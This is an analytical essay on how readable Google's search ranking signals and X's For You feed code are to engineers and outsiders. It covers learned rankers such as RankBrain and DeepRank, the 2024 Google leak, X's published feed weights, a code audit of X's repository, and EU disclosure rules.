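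Kim contrasted Google with Microsoft. He said Microsoft uses machine learning to build very complex systems, so its engineers struggle to find and fix faults. He thought deep learning had made this worse, and called Google's approach a big advantage over Microsoft's search engine, Bing. This is a competitor's opinion, and the public notes contain no example of a fault that Microsoft could not fix. In court, Nayak confirmed that he had never worked at Microsoft. He had heard that it used a lot of machine learning, but not that it used more than Google did between 2015 and 2017.

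Nayak put Google's lead over Bing at three to four points on a 100-point scale of search quality, on which removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower Google's score by about half a point. But the scores come from Google's own raters and guidelines, and Google trains on these ratings while Bing does not, according to a trial slide reproduced by Search Engine Land. Google also has far more users to learn from. Its lead therefore does not show that readable signals helped.

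### Three repairs

The notes also describe particular faults, which are a better test of Kim's claim. One early signal compared how often users clicked a link with how often Google had shown it. Engineers found that the signal depended on the link's position, so for a query like "currency conversion", a page could stay in first place mainly because it was already there.

Suppose the first result gets 300 clicks per 1,000 views and the second gets 150. If a typical page gets 250 clicks in first place and 100 in second, the first result gets 1.2 times as many clicks as its position predicts, and the second gets 1.5 times as many. These figures are invented, but a Google engineer did modify the signal to allow for position. Someone who knew how the original signal worked could find the fault and work out a fix without understanding the rest of the ranker.

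Google had a signal that judged a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it. Advertisers built content farms, large websites full of useless articles, to attract searchers and show them ads. According to Kim, the operators paid students 50 cents per article and produced thousands of articles on each topic. An adjustment was not enough to deal with these sites, so Google started the page quality team to work out which sources were authoritative.

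An engineer could read the link signal and see why such a site scored well, but knowing the cause did not guarantee a fix. Weakening the signal would also have demoted good pages with many links, so Google developed new signals to supply the information it lacked. Even so, Kim said that people still complain about quality more than anything else, and that AI is making the problem worse.

The last case concerns reports that a Holocaust denier's page was Google's top result for "did the Holocaust occur". Nayak said that Google changed its ranking so that reliable results came first, and compared the query with "Michael Jordan". Several people have that name, so varied results are useful. For the Holocaust query, varied results could put a false answer beside the true one.

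The January notes do not identify the signal that caused the result or explain what Google changed, so the case gives little evidence that readable signals made the repair easier. The February notes offer more evidence, because Kim said that Google can modify how a signal responds to unusual cases after public criticism, but his examples are redacted.

### A learned ranker that Google did not trust

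Google had a machine-learned alternative to hand-made ranking years before it adopted one. *Machines versus humans at Google* (2008) quotes the blogger Anand Rajaraman's account of a conversation with Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research. In that account, Google ranked pages with a hand-made formula that combined about 200 signals, even though its best machine-learned model was as good on Google's own quality measures, and sometimes better. KDnuggets' *New Poll* (2008) adds that Google ran the learned model in parallel.

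Norvig suggested two reasons. One was hubris, since the engineers who had written the formula believed they could do better than a machine. The other was fear that a learned model might make catastrophic errors on queries very different from its training data.

This account is second-hand, and part of it is hard to reconcile with later evidence. SEO Book's *Google Does Not Directly Use Search Usage Data in Relevancy Algorithms* quotes a follow-up by Rajaraman saying that Google did not use data about users' behaviour to tune its ranking. Yet Nayak testified that Navboost, a signal based on users' clicks, dates from around 2005. Norvig may have meant only that clicks did not set the formula's weights. His main point, that Google distrusted learned ranking, agrees with Nayak's testimony about the same years.

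The fear of unfamiliar queries is connected to readability, because engineers who can read a formula can estimate what it will do with an input that nobody has tested. Logarithms and one-way effects make this easier. In the invented ranker, a page with ten times as many links as the most-linked page before it would gain only about 1.7 points over that page, and the extra links could not lower its score.

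### RankBrain, RankEmbed and DeepRank

Google changed its approach in 2015 with RankBrain, a neural network that scores how relevant a page is to a query. Nayak called it the biggest single improvement to search that he could remember. RankBrain took too much computation to run on hundreds of pages, so Google used it to adjust the scores of only the top 20 or 30. It could apply what it had learned about one query to another with a similar meaning, but it ignored word order and so treated "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as nearly the same.

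RankEmbed came next. Like the neural network in the earlier pipeline, it matches lists of numbers that represent queries and pages. Google uses it as a ranking signal and to find candidates that ordinary retrieval misses.

DeepRank uses BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, to account for word order and context. For the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy", Google had been showing a page about filling prescriptions. With DeepRank, it showed a page about whether a friend or relative can collect a patient's prescription.

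Engineers understood these systems less well than the older ones. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Paul Haahr* (2016) reports that Haahr, a leading ranking engineer, said Google did not fully understand RankBrain. The same site's *Google Engineer Cites Complexities Around AI Algorithms Explaining Themselves* (2017) quotes Haahr as saying that problems of explaining AI were "coming up at work every day". In court, Nayak was confident that DeepRank had learned something about language and about the world, but said he would be hard-pressed to describe it crisply.

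Google limited what the learned models could decide. Nayak testified that their outputs enter the ranking function as additional signals, which Google balances against others such as page quality. According to the 2019 slide, Google was not turning ranking over entirely to deep learning, because deep learning was "still a black box". The slide also mentioned protections to limit the model. Nayak agreed, and said that handing over the whole ranking would make it very hard to control.

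This arrangement qualifies Kim's statement that almost every signal is hand-crafted. He named RankBrain and DeepRank as exceptions but left out RankEmbed, which the January notes describe as one of Google's primary signals trained with language models. The number of readable signals is also a poor measure of their influence. If a ranker uses 97 readable signals and three opaque ones, the opaque ones may still decide most of the close cases.

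Google's emphasis has also shifted with its legal argument. In 2023, Google wanted to show that search quality did not depend mainly on having more users, and Nayak stressed that learned models needed less and less click data. He said that the BERT version of RankEmbed especially helped with rare queries. According to the 2025 notes, which emphasize the engineers' skill, RankEmbed can perform poorly on rare queries. Both statements may be true, since a system can improve results for rare queries on average and still fail on many of them.

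### Breaking DeepRank into familiar signals

Google has tried to make the learned signals more readable too. Nayak said in the January call that Google could decompose DeepRank's output into signals that resembled the traditional ones. Combining these predicted signals with the traditional ones gave better results. Kim mentioned another system, eDeepRank, which is meant to make signals from language models more transparent by splitting them into components, though he knew few of the details.

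Suppose, as an invented example, that DeepRank gives a page 6 points. A decomposition might credit 3 to the query's words and 2 to words with related meanings, leaving 1 unexplained. An engineer who thinks the page ranks too high could then check whether the related words deserved their 2 points. Such a decomposition is plausible because Lu, Chen and Eickhoff found parts resembling BM25 inside a small neural ranker. But the public notes include no figure for how much of DeepRank's output the familiar components capture.

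Whether this step is designed for understanding also depends on whether the ranker uses the components. If they only summarise a score that DeepRank computes in another way, they are an explanation after the fact. Google got better results by combining predicted and traditional signals, which suggests that the ranker does use them. Even then, the neural network that computes the components remains opaque.

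### How readable parts interact

Engineers could understand every signal and still misunderstand the ranking, because the way the signals are combined can reverse the order of two pages. In the invented example, adding topicality and quality put the second page ahead of the shop's page by 12.0 to 11.5. Multiplying them would put the shop's page ahead by 22.5 (9 × 2.5) to 20 (10 × 2). In the January notes, a black bar covers the name of the component that combines the signals into a single score.

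Under both rules, each signal always moves a page's score in one direction, and each page keeps the same topicality and quality. With multiplication, however, an extra point of topicality no longer adds the same amount to every page's score. It adds 2 to the second page's score and 2.5 to the shop's. To predict the effect of a change, an engineer therefore needs to know the combining rule as well as the signals.

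Some of Google's real signals depend on each other or on the query. Kim said that a site's quality score is generally the same for every query, but that a more technical site may do better on a narrow technical query than one with high-quality general information. Zinkevich recommends that a higher score from one model should never lower the combined score, and warns that combining separately trained models can cause bad behaviour. Zinkevich also points out that updating a learned input may change its meaning. After Google retrains RankBrain, for example, the same score could mean a different degree of relevance.

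Other interactions happen through users' clicks. Nayak testified that improving page quality often makes the results of live experiments slightly worse, because people like to click on sensational headlines. Clicks also accumulate over time, so click-based signals favour older pages unless Google compensates. Navboost uses 13 months of clicks, and users can click only on pages Google shows them. An engineer who redraws the quality curve today therefore changes the clicks that Navboost will use in the coming months, which a plot of the curve would not show.

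After a page is scored, components called twiddlers re-rank the results Google has already selected, and a system called Tangram decides where to put features such as maps. An engineer may be able to explain a page's score with the debugger alone, but may have to trace several more systems to explain where the page appears on the screen.

Google deals with these interactions largely by testing. An engineer runs a proposed change on a set of perhaps 15,000 queries whose results raters have already judged, and sends any new results to the raters. This is easy enough that Google ran 616,386 such experiments, according to a chart in the case. Engineers can use readable signals to choose a repair, then use the tests to check whether it damages other results.

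Testing can still miss unusual queries. In one example from the internal presentation that Search Engine Land quotes, pages with "dvm" (doctor of veterinary medicine) in their titles ranked too low when a query began with "dr". The rated set contained only a couple of relevant examples, while the click data contained about a million. An engineer could write a simple signal for the pattern once someone had noticed it, but finding it by reading curves would have been very difficult.

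### Rebuilding search around language models

Google may not keep its readable ranking function. In January 2025, Nayak said the company was rethinking its search system from the ground up, including how it retrieves pages, ranks them and displays the results, with language models taking a more prominent role.

MUM, a language model that Google announced in 2021, had a thousand times as many parameters as BERT and was too slow to run on every query. Google instead used it to train smaller models for particular tasks, such as recognising when a searcher may be suicidal.

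In September 2026, Google's public guide to its ranking systems still described various signals and systems that work mainly on individual pages, with some signals for whole sites. That is consistent with the design in the court record, but the guide is too general to show how much of the ranking now depends on language models. If a language model supplies one signal among many, engineers can limit its weight, as they did with earlier learned models. If it ranks the results itself, the debugger's signal scores will no longer account for their order, and engineers will need to explain it after the fact.

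## What outsiders can learn about search engines and feeds

Google's engineers can use a debugger to see which signals put one page above another. People outside the company rely on leaks, the results they can record, and whatever the company publishes by choice or under legal pressure. How useful these sources are depends on whether someone wants to predict a ranking, check what a company says about it, or contest a decision.

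### The 2024 Google leak

In 2024, outsiders learned the names of some of Google's ranking components from leaked documents about its internal Content API Warehouse. Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals* notes that these components included twiddlers, which re-rank selected results. An auditor can use such names to ask what a component does, or to notice that a company's public account leaves it out.

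Names are much less useful for predicting a ranking. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes of the February 2025 call with HJ Kim, the leaked documents do not describe the curves and thresholds. In the previous section's invented visit-length signal, moving the midpoint by ten seconds turned a low score into a middling one. The owner of the bicycle repair shop could learn from a leak that Google measures visits and still not know whether a 20-second visit is good or bad.

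Internal documents can also correct a company's public account. Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits* reproduces a 2018 slide about Google's use of clicks. The slide's author told colleagues to discuss the subject only with people who needed to know, called Google's public position "debatable," and asked them not to craft their own. According to a blunter all-hands presentation from 2016, Google hardly looked at documents and mostly watched how people reacted to them. Neither slide contains any thresholds, but someone checking Google's public statements could learn a lot from them.

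### Copying a ranking from its results

Kim thought the leaked documents were not detailed enough to reconstruct the signals, but that data about queries and results would probably be sufficient. This is plausible because every pair of results gives some information about the weights.

If a rival knew that Google adds up logarithms to score pages, it would know that each doubling of an input adds a fixed amount to the score. Doubling a page's links might add a, and doubling its uses of the query's words might add b. If the higher-ranked of two otherwise similar pages has eight times as many links (three doublings) but uses the query's words half as often, then 3a > b. If, in another such pair, the page with twice as many links uses the query's words half as often and ranks lower, then a < b. The rival would then know that a is between a third of b and b, and more pairs could narrow the range.

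A rival can count links and words but cannot see what Google's users click or how long they stay. Kim said that competitors who had the clicks, web addresses and queries could easily work out the main groups of signals in the final score. He thought page quality would be especially easy to copy because it is mostly the same for every query. Pandu Nayak went further and said that even hundreds of query and result combinations are enough to approximate certain signals, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes of the January call. These predictions suited Google's legal case, and the notes do not report a test of them.

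A competitor may be able to approximate Google's ranking closely without obtaining its signals. The January notes propose doing this by distillation, in which engineers train a new model to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. The resulting neural network would often put pages in Google's order, but it would have no curves for anyone to read or redraw. It would also copy Google's mistakes, including any remaining bias towards pages that are already ranked first.

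A copy that matches Google's past results may also rank a new page differently than Google would. As Singh and Anand found with their word lists, a close match can rest on the wrong features. The shop's owner could test changes to her page on a copy, but she would have to make them on the real page to find out whether they worked. An auditor could use a copy to look for suspicious queries and then run those queries on Google itself.

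### X's code in 2023 and 2026

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its For You feed. When it first did so in March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, wrote that outsiders could now "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) starts from this promise.

The 2023 system collected about 1,500 posts for each request, and a neural network predicted how likely the user was to like each post, reply to it or take other actions. The system multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted that the release lacked key parameters, the network's weights and the data. A separate file did give the weights for the predicted actions, including 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, so a reply counted as much as 27 likes. The Center's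 post mistakenly said 27 retweets, but a retweet counted twice as much as a like.

Readers of the code also found labels such as "author_is_elon", "author_is_democrat" and "author_is_republican", which caused a stir. Anil Dash, the head of the software company Glitch, told Fortune (2023) that the reality behind them was probably boring. A label in the code shows that the system can record something about an author, but not that this changes the author's ranking.

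In January 2026, X published a new repository for a rewritten system. In the README, X (2026) says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A transformer called Phoenix, adapted from the language model Grok-1, now predicts how a user will react to each new post, based on the user's history of likes, replies and shares.

A neural network already made the main predictions in 2023, so this change is smaller than it sounds. X removed a layer of named inputs. The older repository's README lists separate components that estimate a user's reputation, sort people into communities and predict whether one user will interact with another. An auditor could ask how much each of these mattered. The new network learns what is relevant from the user's history, so an auditor has fewer named parts to ask about.

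The final step is still a weighted sum. On 13 August 2026, X published the weights it uses, which Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists for Russian readers. The full sum has about sixty terms, by the count in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The table applies four of the weights to two posts with invented probabilities:

| Predicted action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
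|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 2.5% | 0.125 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Report | −234 | 0.002% | −0.005 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| Total | | | 0.115 | | 0.142 |

Post B comes first because people are more likely to reply to it, even though they are less likely to like it and five times as likely to report it. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow its author. If the viewer follows only post A's author, post B's score falls to 0.106 and post A comes first.

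Published weights also allow comparisons over time. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that X cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5, so a predicted reply is now worth 10 predicted likes instead of 27. The paper tests the new weights in a reconstruction of the 2023 feed, a test that required the code.

The weights are still easy to misread. The weight for a report is 468 times as large as the weight for a like (234 versus 0.5), so people soon concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X clarified the next day that the weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have acted. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so for a typical post the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

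X applies several hand-set rules outside the network. It lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, drops posts older than 48 hours, and can move a little-seen post by a small account to around 15th place. Users can understand these rules and sometimes see their effects. Phoenix is also designed so that it cannot compare candidate posts with each other. A post's score therefore does not depend on which others are in the batch, which makes the score easier to interpret.

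The sum doesn't show why Phoenix gave post B a 2.5% chance of a reply. X has released the code for training Phoenix, along with synthetic data and small versions that people can run, but not the trained network that ranks the live feed. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, had warned about this in January in the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. A preference that a programmer once had to write into the code can now come from training, because the network learns that angry posts attract replies. Wiedemann believes that this favours the populist right. Reading the code can't settle whether he is right, because the preference would be in the numbers the network learned in training.

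### An audit that starts from the finished feed

Bekavac and Mayer examined the September 2025 version of X's older repository. It has about 615,000 lines, too many to read in order, so they started with the code that assembles the finished feed and worked backwards. They kept only code that the running product could reach, and followed each input until it ended in the repository or in something X had not released. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help trace references, and checked every finding against the code themselves.

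They then sorted the components by how much an auditor can see:

| Class | What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | the rule and its numbers | the 48-hour age limit |
| II | the rule, but not the numbers X runs it with | the reduction for authors the viewer does not follow |
| III | only a request to an outside service and the form of its answer | Grok's labels for spam and violence |
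| IV | only a name | the list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra ways into feeds |

One post can pass through all these classes except the last. Bekavac and Mayer trace a reply whose author pays for a blue checkmark as it is shown to a user who does not follow that author. The age limit is fully visible. An external model then predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and the system combines them using weights that X sets outside the code. The system multiplies the score by 0.75 because the post is a reply, and by 0.75 again because the user does not follow its author. This leaves the post with 56% of its score, unless X uses other values in practice. Up to four filters can then remove the post if Grok has labelled it as gore, adult content, spam or violence.

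The audit found 13 "dead ends", places where running code depends on something missing from the release. All 30 engagement weights are set to zero in the published code, so as published it would give every post a score of zero. X had published the code that moves posts through its system but not the parts that decide which posts to filter and how to rank them.

A rule that outsiders can read in the code can disappear within two years, as happened with X's paid checkmark. If an author had a blue checkmark, the 2023 code multiplied their posts' scores by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025 those multipliers no longer ran, and the checkmark was instead an input to the ranking model, which could raise or lower a post's score because of it. An auditor could have read the advantage of paying directly from the 2023 code, but measuring it now would require X to score matched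 posts with the checkmark switched on and off.

Outsiders could check one of X's statements from the code alone, at least within the release. Grok can label a post's political inclination, and X wrote in a code comment that the label "does not affect the recommendations". Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score adjustment or model input that uses it. However, the system can also log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts it showed each user. This logging is off by default, and the release does not show whether X has turned it on or what X does with the counts.

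The published code also contains 36 references to missing parameters that would have looked like further dead ends, but they are in leftover 2023 code that is no longer run. An auditor who doesn't check whether published code is still in use can easily report a mechanism that the company has abandoned.

A careful reading of the released code shows only what that code does. Bekavac and Mayer could not tell which settings were active or how often a filter removed a post. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes, a doubt several readers raised in the comments on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the older repository has had only two substantive updates since its first release. The audit does not cover the 2026 repository, where X has since published the kind of weights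 missing from the older one.

### Measuring the feed's effects

Other audits study what the feed shows people or does to them, without examining the code. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) reports on research with nearly 5,000 X users, which suggests that turning on the For You feed may make their political opinions more conservative. The effect persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. No one could have learned this from the repository, because it depends on what people post and how readers respond.

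But a result like this does not show what caused the shift. It could come from the posts the system collects, the weights, the paid checkmarks or the network's predictions, and each would need a different remedy. Bekavac and Mayer suggest combining the two kinds of audit, using measurements to establish that a problem exists and code to locate it.

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest. One possible reason is that the published sum adds five points times the chance of a reply, whether the reply is friendly or angry. A researcher with access to the live system could test this by lowering that weight for some users and seeing whether their feeds became less angry.

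### Disclosure rules and notices to users

According to Bekavac and Mayer's summary, Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option not based on profiling.

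A list of main parameters has the same limits as Google's public guide for shop owners, and it may also leave out decisions users would want to know about. Bekavac and Mayer think X's selection of evergreen posts would plausibly count as a main parameter if it is active, but the code doesn't show who selects the posts or how. The right to an alternative feed is more practical because users can switch without understanding the ranking.

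In August 2026, X also began testing Under the Hood, a tool that lets some users download statistics on the labels X applied to their account and posts over the past month. Some of these labels leave a post visible to followers but keep it out of recommendations to strangers. If the bicycle repair shop's posts suddenly stopped reaching new people, the owner could check whether X had labelled any of them as spam.

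She would then have grounds for a complaint, but perhaps not enough to win it. The file contains totals, and a label's name does not tell her why a post receives it. Names can also mislead. Bekavac and Mayer describe a list of blocked web addresses in Muse, an AI agent made by Meta. The agent was told that the addresses were on a "safety blocklist", but they included the websites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

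Enforcement has so far concentrated on duties that don't concern ranking. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for the misleading design of its checkmark, faults in its public archive of advertisements, and its failure to give researchers proper access to data. The Commission has since opened a formal investigation into the risks of Grok's deployment in the EU. In July 2026 the consumer organisation BEUC argued that X may have to label posts as advertisements if a paid subscription boosts them. Bekavac and Mayer could not determine from the code whether paying still boosts a post.

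### The case for withholding detail

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret. One of Google's internal slides describes attempts to manipulate search results as "continuous, sophisticated, and well-funded". Content farms had already exploited Google's use of links, and disclosing precise thresholds would make such attacks easier. A spammer who knew that the invented visit-length signal had a midpoint of 30 seconds would know how long to delay visitors.

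According to another slide in the same presentation, search optimisers, patent trolls and competitors would all use leaks against Google. Companies would also have less reason to do years of work if competitors could copy it in a few weeks.

Neither argument justifies keeping everything secret. The Knight First Amendment Institute wrote after X's 2023 release that the risk of manipulation is not in principle an argument against transparency, because platforms can detect manipulation and make their systems more resistant to it. In X's 2026 code, for example, a report affects ranking only if the post appeared in the reporting user's own home feed, and it mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should achieve little, even if everyone in it has read the code. A spam threshold, however, stops working once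 spammers know it.

The stronger reply is that an auditor can see things that the public cannot. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can get non-public data to study systemic risks, subject to formal access controls, and regulators can demand an explanation of a recommender system's design and logic. The article neither mentions source code nor rules it out. According to Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, X let some researchers look at its ranking code before the August release. An auditor bound by confidentiality could examine a spam threshold without revealing it to spammers and judge whether the company needs to keep it secret, which outsiders cannot assess from a partial release.

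An auditor needs more than code, especially when a language model supplies the labels. X's system uses Grok to label a post once, then stores the labels. Running Grok on the same post again may produce a different label, even with the same prompt and model. To find out why a post disappeared, the auditor would need the stored label, the prompt, and the settings that were active that day.
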